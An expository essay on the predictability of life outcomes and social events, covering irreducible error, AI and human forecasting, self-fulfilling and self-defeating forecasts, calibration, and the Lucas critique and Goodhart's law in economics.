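Individual lives are hard to predict even with excellent data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine and including data from interviews with parents and teachers. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could train their models on the real outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers tested the models on other families.

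The organisers scored each entry by its *R*², the fraction by which its average squared error was smaller than that from predicting the average for everybody. A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting the average scores about 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was only about 11% smaller than from predicting the average. A simple model with four variables did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. Three of its variables described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine.

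The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to what actually happened. This suggests that cleverer analysis of the same data wouldn't have helped much. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the contest took place in 2017 and every team learned from the same couple of thousand families.

A follow-up paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024), divides the average squared error into two parts. Irreducible error comes from differences between people who look identical in the data. Learning error comes from misjudging the average for such people. Suppose a large group of children have identical records, and half later have a grade average of 2.5 and half 3.5. The best possible forecast for each child is 3.0, which has an average squared error of 0.25. Forecasting 3.2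 instead adds a learning error of 0.04. An AI with only those records could remove the 0.04 but not the 0.25, however capable it was.

The researchers then interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed. A girl they call Bella did much worse than expected because her father died after the last data collection. A boy they call Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 but reported 1.75 for a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games there. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when she was small, which no survey question had covered.

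Error is therefore irreducible only for a particular set of data. A survey could have asked about Lola's neighbour, and a forecaster who looked again when Bella was 14 would have known about her father. But collecting more variables doesn't automatically help, because a model also needs enough cases to learn how they relate to the outcome. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, they would allow 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

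These results limit predictions about individuals more than predictions about populations. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members vary a lot. If 10,000 children had the identical records in the example, chance would move their average grade by only about 0.005 points, provided their lives varied independently. A recession that hit all their families at once could move the average much further.

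### Are human forecasters already near the limit?

Narayanan, one of many co-authors of the paper on the Challenge, later applied the idea of irreducible error to world politics. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, he and Kapoor argue that computers beat people so decisively at chess because speed matters there, and that few real-world tasks are like chess. They think trained people are already close to the limit that chance sets in many real-world tasks. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

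An AI that beat the typical superforecaster would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since it might still fail to beat a well-equipped team. They acknowledge that the prediction isn't fully precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. The main weakness of their argument is that they don't estimate the size of the irreducible error. Researchers could measure unpredictability in the Music Lab by comparing eight worlds, but they can't do the same for an election because it happens only once.

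One indirect way to look for a limit is to measure how much skilled forecasters gain over simple methods. In a 2010 study, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films, which could mean that both methods were close to the limit. In the Astral Codex Ten essay on whether forecasting has room at the top, Alexander replies that these percentages refer to root mean squared error, which is easy to misread. For example, a forecaster who always says 50% has an error of 0.5. One who picks the winner 60% of the time, and says 60%, has an error of 0.49, only 2% lower. Yet by betting on those picks at even odds, the second forecaster would make an average profit of 20% of the stake. Small gains in accuracy can therefore be valuable to someone who acts on many forecasts.

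In July 2026, Alexander returned to the subject in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He wrote that he had thought about this prediction longer than any other by Narayanan and Kapoor without finding a decisive refutation, and he called forecasting "a great test case". If AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If it keeps improving, he expects it to pass people in other skills too. The first inference is doubtful, because a limit set by chance in world politics would be weak evidence of a limit in mathematics, where a proof doesn't depend on luck.

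Narayanan and Kapoor restated their broader thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in September 2025, and said they were expanding it into a book for 2027. That was before much of AI's recent progress in forecasting. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, the Hindustan Times reported. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of this at 15% in July.

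### Telling a ceiling from a crossing

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, we should expect AI to match the best human forecasters, but an AI on its way to a much higher level would also match them at some point. The Forecasting Research Institute says that AI may yet exceed the superforecasters. An AI that relied on human forecasts could even stop at the human level when no limit existed there. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions in which an AI did no better than the market. According to the AI's explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market information.

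Trading profits don't settle the question either, because an AI could make a lot of money without predicting any single event more accurately than the best human forecaster. The founder of one start-up told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believed this but attributed such profits partly to speed and diligence, since an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

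The clearest evidence against a ceiling would be a lasting AI lead over teams of top forecasters with software tools, with both sides answering the same new geopolitical questions at the same time and neither seeing market prices. The test would need many questions. Suppose the AI's squared error is really 0.01 lower on average, and the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 50 questions, roughly the length of a Metaculus Cup, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.014, so luck could easily hide the lead. Over 800 questions, it would be 0.0035, and the lead would probably be clear.

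The test should also compare forecasts made at different times before the event. If errors grow exponentially, a much better forecaster may gain only a little time. For example, it could be as accurate six months ahead as people are four months ahead. A test with only questions about the following week might miss this advantage.

A ceiling would be harder to establish. The best evidence would be several years in which models' accuracy on new geopolitical questions stayed at the human level, even as new models improved at other tasks and had better data and more time to reason. Even then, the models might share a weakness that a different design would fix. Simulated worlds such as the Freeciv games could help check for this by showing how far a forecaster's estimates are from the true probabilities. Alexander expects a good indication by mid-2027 and a decisive answer by mid-2028.

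Even if accuracy has a ceiling, AI forecasts would still be much cheaper than human ones. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It processed hundreds of sources and gave an estimate of 7% in five minutes, for $8. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. By his estimate, a team of superforecasters would charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. A political campaign could therefore afford AI forecasts for every district and every draft of an advertisement, even if none of them was more accurate than a good human forecast.

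## Can a forecast come true when people react to it?

Publishing a forecast makes it one of the causes of the outcome, a problem separate from chance or chaos. For this reason, Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was impossible in 1928, when many economists hoped new statistical methods would let them predict the course of the economy. Correcting the forecast for the public's reaction doesn't seem to help, because people then react to the corrected forecast, which needs another correction, and so on without end.

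Suppose an election office forecasts turnout in a town where people are less likely to vote if they expect many others to. If the office publishes a forecast *f* and everybody believes it, turnout is 0.9 − 0.6*f*. Without a forecast, people expect half the town to vote, and turnout is 60%. The office correctly predicts this and publishes 60%. It then keeps revising its forecast to match the turnout that the previous one would produce.

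| Forecast published | Turnout that follows |
|---|---|
| 60% | 54% |
| 54% | 57.6% |
| 57.6% | 55.4% |
| 55.4% | 56.7% |
| 56.25% | 56.25% |

The first four forecasts fail because people react to them, as Morgenstern expected. The fifth comes true even though everyone in town has heard it and reacted.

### The theorem of 1954

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and the social scientist Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that under quite general conditions there is a forecast that will come true even after people react to it. They used a response function, *R*, where *R*(*f*) is the outcome if forecast *f* is published. A forecast that comes true is a fixed point, where *R*(*f*) = *f*. They proved that at least one fixed point exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and *R* is continuous, meaning that a very slight change in the forecast never makes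 the outcome jump.

The proof is short when the forecast is a single number between 0 and 1. It uses the gap between outcome and forecast, *R*(*f*) − *f*. The gap can't be negative when the forecast is 0, because no outcome is below 0, and it can't be positive when the forecast is 1, because no outcome is above 1. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the gap changes without jumping, so it must equal zero somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same argument as an exercise in drawing a line from the left side of a square to the right side, which nobody can do without crossing the diagonal or lifting the pencil. For forecasts of several quantities at once, such as many prices, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology.

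In the town, the forecast must satisfy *f* = 0.9 − 0.6*f*, so 1.6*f* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5625. Turnout can't vary continuously because votes come in whole numbers, but this hardly matters in an electorate of a million, where one vote changes turnout by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

The theorem's fixed point exists whether or not repeated corrections lead to it. If turnout were 1 − *f*, for example, a forecast of 60% would produce a turnout of 40%, a forecast of 40% would produce 60%, and the corrections would alternate forever. A forecast of 50% would still come true, and a forecaster who knows the response function can find it by solving an equation, without publishing any failed forecasts first. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that repeated corrections eventually produce an accurate forecast, as they nearly do for the office in the table. Grunberg and Modigliani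 (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it.

### What the forecaster has to know

The response function is hard to know. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster needs to know how far people will believe the forecast as well as how they will act on it. If only half the town believes the office and the rest still expect a turnout of 50%, turnout is 0.75 − 0.3*f* and the fixed point is 57.7%. If the office assumed that everyone believed its forecast, it would publish 56.25%, and turnout would be 58.1%, about two points higher than forecast.

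A response function is a set of causal forecasts, one for each number the forecaster might publish. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting lie in making a correct private forecast. This seems too optimistic, because an AI could forecast turnout very well in towns where nobody publishes a forecast and still be unable to predict how publishing one would affect turnout.

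Experience can make up for some of this ignorance. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations when they turn out to be wrong. Some of them, whom he calls "hermits", do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. If there are enough hermits and a correct private forecast is possible, a correct public forecast is also possible, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. The people in the town are hermits of a kind. After several similar elections, they might learn to expect a turnout of 56.25% without a forecast. The office could then publish that number and be right whether or not people believed it, but the forecast wouldn't tell them anything new.

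The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of forecast an economist might want to publish. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to a model of a whole market economy under uncertainty, where a correct forecast has to be right statistically. Unless the forecaster used only a very narrow class of data, a correct public forecast might not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

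### When the response jumps

The proof fails without continuity. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) argued that voters' reactions are likely to jump when an election forecast crosses 50%, because the predicted winner changes. Suppose candidate A would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a forecast shows A winning, 5% of all voters switch from A to the underdog, and A loses with 47%. If the forecast shows A losing, nobody switches and A wins with 52%, so no published forecast can even name the right winner.

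The example depends on how many voters switch. If only 1% did, a forecast of 51% for A would come true. Real voters also switch at different points. If some react when A's forecast lead is one point, others at three and others at five, the total changes gradually with the forecast, and a fixed point may exist. In a large population, the total changes abruptly only if many people react at the same threshold, but the point where one candidate overtakes the other is an obvious threshold to share.

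In the most extreme case, people always do the opposite of what the forecast suggests. Suppose people visit a small beach only if the published chance of crowding is below 50%. A forecast of 49% fills the beach, and a forecast of 51% leaves it empty. Every possible forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points, however intelligent the forecaster is.

### Forecasts that are right on average

A forecaster who can't be right each day may still be calibrated over many days. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which can produce any sequence of events. If the forecaster doesn't randomise, some sequence will make the forecasts badly calibrated. But a forecaster who chooses partly at random can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the actual frequencies, whatever Nature does.

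At the beach, the forecaster could toss a coin each morning to choose between forecasting a 49% and a 51% chance of a crowd. If people have to decide whether to go before they see the result, they can't arrange to come only on the 49% days. So if the beach is crowded half the time, both numbers will be about right. If it is crowded more often, the forecaster will notice and switch to higher numbers.

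This protection disappears if people see the number first. The beach is then crowded whenever the forecast is 49% and empty whenever it is 51%, so neither number is close to how often the beach is crowded after that forecast. Foster and Hart (2021) show in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* that forecasts can still meet a weaker standard, which groups together days with nearly equal forecasts. If each number is forecast on 50 of 100 days, the average forecast is 50% and the beach is crowded on 50 days, which is an excellent record by the weaker standard.

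The forecaster doesn't need a coin to meet the weaker standard. Foster and Hart choose each forecast so that its error tends to offset earlier ones. If the forecaster says 51% on Monday and the beach is empty, the forecast was 51 points too high. Saying 49% on Tuesday fills the beach, so that forecast is 51 points too low and the two errors cancel. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because it improves the past record without predicting anything about tomorrow.

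These forecasts are useless to someone who wants a quiet swim and takes the numbers at face value. A forecaster can be calibrated and know almost nothing. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster predicts a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another always predicts 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

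In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the computer scientist Juan Carlos Perdomo extends these results to forecasts that influence their own outcomes. He proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if the response function jumps and the forecaster doesn't know it. The forecaster publishes a forecast, observes the outcome, and uses the errors so far to choose the next one. After many rounds, the forecaster makes each new forecast with a rule picked at random from the earlier rounds. The guaranteed limit on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it.

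Perdomo's forecasts can also be right on average within many groups at once, such as older and younger patients. This answers much of the objection that nobody knows the response function, at least for events that repeat often, such as the thousands of similar journeys a navigation service can observe each day. A government can't rerun an election many times to learn how voters respond to its forecasts.

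Perdomo also shows how uninformative a calibrated forecast can be. In one example, the true probability is one percentage point above any forecast of 50% or lower and one point below any higher forecast. This jump at 50% means there is no fixed point. A forecaster can choose at random between 50% and 50.1%, for which the true probabilities are 51% and 49.1%, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%. But the average squared error is about 0.25, no better than always forecasting 50%, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes.

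Much more accurate forecasts are possible in the same example. If the forecaster says 0%, the event happens 1% of the time, and if the forecaster says 100%, it happens 99% of the time. The average squared error is 0.01 in both cases. Machine learning researchers would call these two forecasts "optimal" and the forecasts near 50% "stable". Someone who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer either of the two optimal forecasts, even though the event almost never happens with one and almost always happens with the other.

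### Can a secret forecast be defeated?

Scriven's main argument is that a forecast may fail even if the forecaster keeps it secret. He imagines a person who wants above all to avoid being predicted, as a poker player or a general might. If this person knows everything the predictor knows and has time to do the same calculation, they can work out the forecast themselves and then do something else.

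Scriven argues by contradiction. Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the person will turn left. The person has the same information, works out the same prediction, and turns right, which contradicts the assumption. Predicting "right" to allow for the person's stubbornness doesn't help, because the person can work out that prediction too and turn left. Scriven concludes that no amount of knowledge about people would make all of their behaviour predictable.

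In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson point out that this proof relies on an unstated assumption that both the predictor and the avoider can finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will calculate, and the avoider has to work out what the predictor will calculate, so the more work one does, the more the other has to do. There may be no amount of computing power that lets both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider doesn't learn the prediction in time, and it comes true. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess.

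Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be an avoider who defeats it, but they deny that one avoider could defeat every possible predictor, which is what Scriven's argument requires. Giving the avoider unlimited time doesn't solve the problem, because a predictor with the same unlimited time would also keep calculating, and neither would ever finish.

Their reply seems right, and it makes the outcome depend on which side can calculate more. An AI that forecasts voters much better than they can forecast it would usually finish its calculation first. A voter could still toss a coin, which takes no calculation. Scriven recommends this to anyone who can't reproduce the prediction. With two options, it leaves the predictor a one-in-two chance of being right. But coin tossing protects individuals much better than it protects populations, because independent choices cancel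 out in a large electorate.

Scriven also argues that a single rich person could deliberately prove a forecast about a whole group wrong. That is true if the forecast is exact to the last vote, but making it wrong by one percentage point in an electorate of a million would mean changing the net result by 10,000 votes. Most people who react to forecasts are also not trying to prove them wrong. The people in the turnout example only want to know whether voting is worth the trouble, which is why a correct public forecast can exist there.

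### Accurate forecasts and control

Being able to publish an accurate forecast doesn't give the publisher control of the outcome. Suppose the election office wants a turnout of 80%. If everybody believes its forecasts, the only one that will come true is 56.25%. The office could get 80% by forecasting 16.7%, but that forecast would be wrong by 63 points. People would probably believe its next forecast less, and the method would soon stop working.

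The office has better options if it can change the response function itself. Suppose it opens more polling stations, which would raise turnout by ten points if people's expectations stayed the same. Turnout is now 1.0 − 0.6*f*, and the new fixed point is 62.5%. Some people stay at home because they expect a higher turnout, which reduces the gain from ten points to 6.25.

Reflexivity makes steering easier when people copy each other. Suppose turnout is instead 0.2 + 0.6*f*, because people are more likely to vote when they expect others to. The fixed point is then 50%. The same ten-point push changes the rule to 0.3 + 0.6*f* and raises the fixed point to 75%, so the office gains 25 points. To predict whether people's reactions will help or hinder, an actor therefore needs to know which way they react and how strongly.

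Copying can also create several fixed points, and then whoever publishes the forecast may be able to choose between them without saying anything false. In the election example, suppose A would get 48% if nobody published a forecast, and 5% of all voters would switch to A only if they heard A was ahead. A forecast of 48% for A would come true, but so would a forecast of 53%, because it would bring A the extra five points. A trusted pollster who knew this could decide who wins by choosing which forecast to publish.

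In this simple two-way race, such a bandwagon effect can't rule out correct forecasts, although Scriven thought bandwagons could do so in the same way as sympathy for the underdog. A bandwagon moves the outcome towards the forecast, whereas sympathy for the underdog moves it away and can leave no forecast that would come true. With a bandwagon of five points, there are two correct forecasts whenever A's support without a forecast is above 45% and no higher than 50%. Outside that range there is only one, so an honest pollster can't choose the winner.

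There is good evidence that voters react to who is ahead. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Pons and Tricaud of 22,557 French parliamentary and local elections. Public rankings of the candidates encouraged both strategic voting and a bandwagon effect, and these effects were as strong in recent elections as 60 years earlier. This doesn't establish that, in any of those elections, two different forecasts would each have come true if published. That would depend on how many voters a forecast could sway and how close the race already was.

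Merton's bank is a more familiar case. Suppose that when people hear that a share *f* of depositors will withdraw their money today, the share who do so is 3*f*² − 2*f*³. This response is continuous and has fixed points at 0%, 50% and 100%, so any of those three forecasts would come true if people heard it. A trusted regulator who announces that nobody will withdraw is right, and so is somebody who spreads a convincing rumour that everybody will.

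The forecast of 50% also comes true, but small errors in it grow. If the regulator says 55% by mistake, 57.5% of depositors withdraw. If the next forecast is 57.5%, the share rises to 61%, and further corrections lead towards 100%. The outcomes at either end are stable because small errors there shrink. A publisher who doesn't know the response function exactly could therefore bring about calm or panic much more reliably than anything in between.

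Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers". When all or nearly all of a group are trackers, a correct public forecast may be possible even though a correct private one isn't. Someone forecasting privately may have no way to tell whether the bank's depositors will panic, because that depends on what the depositors come to believe. A trusted announcement can settle what they believe. The forecaster then mainly needs to be believed, and knowing more about the depositors may matter much less.

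Perdomo notes that calibrated forecasts that shape events can look like very good forecasts that had no influence. To measure the influence, an observer would need evidence of what happens when people hear a different forecast, for example from similar towns that received different forecasts at random.

Competing forecasts also limit the publisher's choice. Suppose two pollsters forecast 48% and 53% for A, and the voters who might join the bandwagon split evenly over which forecast they believe. A then wins with 50.5%, and both forecasts of A's share are wrong.

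## Do regularities in behaviour survive when policy exploits them?

Even when a government keeps its forecasts secret, people can see what it does and change their expectations. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that this made the leading economic models useless for comparing policies, even though the models forecast well. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique and have disputed for fifty years how much it matters in practice.

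### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that British wages between 1861 and 1913 tended to rise faster when unemployment was lower. Other economists soon drew a similar curve for prices, and it seemed that governments could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow called this trade-off a "menu of choice", but warned in the same pages that policy might shift the curve (quoted in Vansteenberghe, 2026, *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*).

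Suppose a country's unemployment rate is always 5% minus half of surprise inflation, the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expected. Surprise inflation lowers unemployment because a baker who sees the price of bread rise can't tell at first whether bread has become more valuable or all prices are going up. If bread seems to have become more valuable, the baker hires somebody and bakes more. A baker who expected all prices to rise has no reason to do so.

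In a hypothetical economy, inflation has varied slightly around 2% for many years, and people expect 2%. An analyst finds that the unemployment rate equals 6% minus half the inflation rate. The equation fits the data perfectly, and it implies that 6% inflation would cut unemployment to 3%. The government decides to try raising inflation to 6%.

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment according to the old equation | Actual unemployment |
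|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| First year of the policy | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Once people expect 6% | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| First year back at 2% | 2% | 6% | 5% | 7% |

The policy works until people stop expecting 2% inflation. After that, the country has higher inflation and the same unemployment as before, and getting inflation back to 2% requires a year of 7% unemployment. The government could hold unemployment at 3% only by surprising people with higher inflation every year. If they always expected last year's inflation to continue, it would have to produce inflation of 6%, then 10%, then 14%, and so on.

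The analyst made no statistical mistake. The 6 in the equation was 5 plus half of the 2% inflation that people expected, but because expected inflation never changed during those years, the analyst couldn't have detected its effect from the data.

### Lucas's general argument

Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that almost no relation in the economic models of the time was policy-invariant, meaning that it stays the same when the rule behind a policy changes. Economists estimated the numbers in their equations from past data, then used those equations to predict the effects of a different path for taxes or interest rates. These predictions are valid only if the equations still hold under the new rule. But the equations describe people's decisions, which depend on what they expect, and sensible expectations depend on the policy rule.

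One of his examples concerns how much people spend. Suppose they spend 90% of what they regard as their lasting income, and experience has taught them that only about a third of a typical change in income will last. An economist who studies them will find that they spend about £30 of an extra £100 in the first year. If the government now announces a permanent tax cut worth £100 a year, they will spend £90 of it straight away. If it announces a single payment of £100, they will spread it over many years and spend perhaps £5 in the first. The economist's equation predicts £30 in both cases. (The figures are invented, but they follow from Lucas's formulas.)

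Expectations can also make a policy more powerful. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how an American tax credit affected companies' investment, assuming that companies expected the credit to last. But a company that expects the credit to end soon has a reason to buy machines now. Lucas calculated that a credit that was typically absent for five years and then available for one could have about 4.5 times the effect implied by the standard method. He thought more realistic delays would reduce this somewhat. A government that used the standard method to set such a credit would raise investment far more than it intended.

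Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term and would probably improve. He pointed out that forecasters kept adjusting their equations when recent errors ran in one direction, which helps them predict the next few months but not the effects of a new policy. In the Phillips curve example, an analyst who re-estimated the equation every year would soon forecast 5% unemployment correctly, but only after the government had acted on the old estimate.

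### Two theories that fit the same data

More data from the years of 2% inflation would not have helped the analyst choose between two theories. In the first, unemployment is 6 minus half of inflation, whatever people expect. In the second, it is 5 minus half of surprise inflation. The theories make identical predictions as long as people expect 2% inflation. But if policy raised inflation to 6%, which nobody has tried, and people came to expect it, the first theory predicts 3% unemployment and the second predicts 5%. Vansteenberghe credits Thomas Sargent with the sharpest version of this point, in a 1976 paper on pairs of models that fit the data equally well but differ in which one still holds after policy changes.

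This problem arose in a dispute around 1970 over whether inflation could permanently lower unemployment. Economists tested the idea by measuring how much of past inflation fed through into current wages, reasoning that the figure would be 1 if people fully adjusted to inflation. By Vansteenberghe's account, Robert Gordon got 0.45 and concluded that a government could keep unemployment lower by accepting higher but stable inflation. Sargent showed in 1971 that this didn't follow. If inflation had usually fallen back after a rise, people who understood this would expect only part of any increase to last. Suppose that 45% of a typical rise remained a year later. The figure would then be 0.45 even if workers insisted on full compensation for the inflation they expected, and it would rise to 1 if the government made higher inflation permanent.

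Both examples concern data from a single regime, a period in which the policy rule stayed the same. Data from several regimes are better because they can show whether a relation broke when the rule changed. But a relation that survived every past change may still fail at the next one.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, proposed what is now called Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody tries to use it for control. The Bank's economists had found a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. In 1971 the authorities removed limits on bank lending and planned to control money growth through interest rates instead. The relation soon broke down, and the money supply grew much faster than predicted.

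In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government nevertheless centred its plan to reduce inflation on a target for sterling M3, a broad measure of money. It aimed for growth of 7% to 11% in the first year, but growth was far higher. Inflation fell anyway, from over 20% in the spring of 1980 to about 5% in 1983. Part of the overshoot came from the end of a restriction on the growth of banks' deposits. Banks had avoided it by arranging business in ways that the official figure missed, and in 1980 this business came back into the figure. The rules for banks changed at the same time as the policy, so the episode is not a clean test of the Lucas critique. But it shows that a relation can fail because companies arrange their business differently, even if nobody's expectations change.

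The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated his own law in the 1970s while writing about how to evaluate social programmes. The more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more reason people have to distort it, and the more the number distorts the work it is supposed to measure. In Texarkana, for example, a company whose pay depended on test scores taught the pupils the answers to questions on the test. The scores rose but no longer showed how much the pupils had learned. An AI that steered by the number of crimes the police recorded could similarly hit its target without reducing crime.

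### How large is the effect in practice?

Economists widely accept Lucas's logic, but they have had trouble finding the effect in real data. Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article that a large citation index listed as citing his paper and found virtually no evidence for the critique. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a quantitative review of the literature, found that support for the critique disappeared once it discounted studies with questionable models.

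*Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999 working paper, revised 2003) compared two kinds of small model of the American economy between 1966 and 1997. Backward-looking models, the kind Lucas criticised, predict inflation and output from the past values of each and from interest rates. Forward-looking models, which economists developed largely in response to Lucas, explicitly include people's expectations. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, changed its operating methods or its leader in 1979, 1982 and 1987. If Lucas was right, the backward-looking model should have broken down around those dates.

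The backward-looking model passed all the main tests for a break at those dates (the lowest p-value was 0.19), while the forward-looking models failed every one. When Estrella and Fuhrer let the data choose the date of the break, the backward-looking model failed too, though less badly than the others (p = 0.019, against less than 0.001). They concluded only that it was somewhat more stable. They also found that the forward-looking models fitted the data poorly. A model that describes expectations wrongly may be a worse guide than one that leaves them out.

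Rudebusch suggested an explanation in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2002, published in a journal in 2005). By one estimate, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation before 1980, and by 1.53 points after 1987. Rudebusch simulated economies in which people looked ahead and understood the policy rule, so the Lucas critique was true by construction. Halfway through each simulation, the central bank switched from a rule like the pre-1980 one to a rule like the post-1987 one. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model to the results and ran a standard test for a break.

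A test of this kind raises a false alarm in about 5% of samples when nothing has changed. Across the combinations of rules and models in the main experiment, it typically detected the switch in only 6% of samples, and never in more than 15.8%. Rudebusch also judged that the difference between the coefficients before and after the switch had little economic importance. When the simulated economy was much more sensitive to interest rates, the test detected the switch in up to 45% of samples.

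Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, also used simulations but suggested that weak tests could explain the lack of evidence. The effect was large in Lindé's simulated economy, but a common test couldn't detect it with the amount of data economists usually have. Rudebusch replied that Lindé's model matched real economies poorly and described policy in terms of the money supply. He also thought weak tests were an unlikely explanation, since similar tests had found breaks in the Federal Reserve's behaviour and in several forward-looking models.

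Rudebusch's setup of the early rule may also matter. If a central bank raises interest rates by less than inflation rises, the real cost of borrowing falls and inflation can run out of control. His method required a stable economy, so he raised the early response from 0.81 to 1.1 and increased the later one to keep the gap between them. Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, used a model that allowed for the weak early response. They found that the change of rule altered the size of the random errors as well as the coefficients. Once they accounted for this, the critique did matter empirically.

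These results support only the conclusion that an old relation may remain a good approximation when a central bank moderately changes how strongly it reacts to events. Rudebusch left out changes in the inflation target, which he called an "obvious" case of the critique, and warned against relying on backward-looking models for rules outside historical experience. The move from 2% to 6% inflation in the Phillips curve example is a change of target, so these tests give no reason to think the old equation would have held after that change.

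### Successful policy hides its own effects

A policy that works well can also appear to have no effect, or the opposite effect. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro showed this for the Phillips curve in 2020. Suppose inflation is 2%, plus the effect of oil prices, plus half a point for each point by which output exceeds its normal level. For each point that oil adds to inflation, the central bank lowers output by one point, which offsets half the rise. The data then show higher inflation when output is lower, even though lowering output reduces inflation.

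| Effect of oil prices on inflation | Output compared with normal | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| +2 points | −2% | 3% |
| None | 0% | 2% |
| −2 points | +2% | 1% |

An analyst who saw only the last two columns would find that inflation is lower when output is higher, and might advise the bank to fight inflation by boosting output, which would actually raise inflation. In McLeay and Tenreyro's own illustration, which Vansteenberghe reports, the simple method gives a slope of −1/6 although the real slope is positive.

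This makes steering hard for outsiders to study. Someone who studied a well-steered society might find no correlation between the actor's interventions and the outcome, and conclude that the interventions did nothing. An AI that took over from a competent central bank and learned only from the bank's records could likewise misjudge the effect of interest rates.

McLeay and Tenreyro describe some ways around the problem. Researchers can measure the oil shocks and control for them, look for changes in output that had nothing to do with oil, or compare regions. Comparing regions helps because the Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country and won't raise it to cool a boom in Texas alone, so the boom's effect on Texan prices remains visible. Hazell and colleagues took this approach in 2022 and found a fairly flat Phillips curve that had become only modestly flatter since the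 1980s. However, they still needed a model to apply their regional results to the whole country, because people in every region share the same expectations about national policy.

### Predicting a new rule from past surprises

Central banks sometimes depart from their usual behaviour, and economists can measure what follows. These surprises are the closest thing economists have to experiments with national policy. But after a surprise, people still expect the bank to follow its usual rule, whereas a new rule also changes what they expect it to do in future. So it isn't obvious that economists can use the effects of surprises to predict the effects of a new rule.

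McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, proved that under certain conditions past data can be used to predict the effects of a new policy rule. Suppose that when oil prices rise, a new rule would set interest rates one percentage point higher this year and half a point higher next year than the old rule would. Suppose also that past data contain two kinds of surprise change in interest rates.

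- An unexpected rise of one point, for this year only, lowers this year's inflation by 0.3 points.
- An announcement that rates will be one point higher next year lowers this year's inflation by 0.2 points.

Adding the first surprise to half of the second leads people to expect the same path of interest rates as the new rule would. If they care only about that path, they will behave as they would under the rule, so the new rule would lower this year's inflation by 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 points. An older method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, uses only the first kind of surprise and repeats it each year. It would give 0.3 points, because it assumes that people don't expect the second rise.

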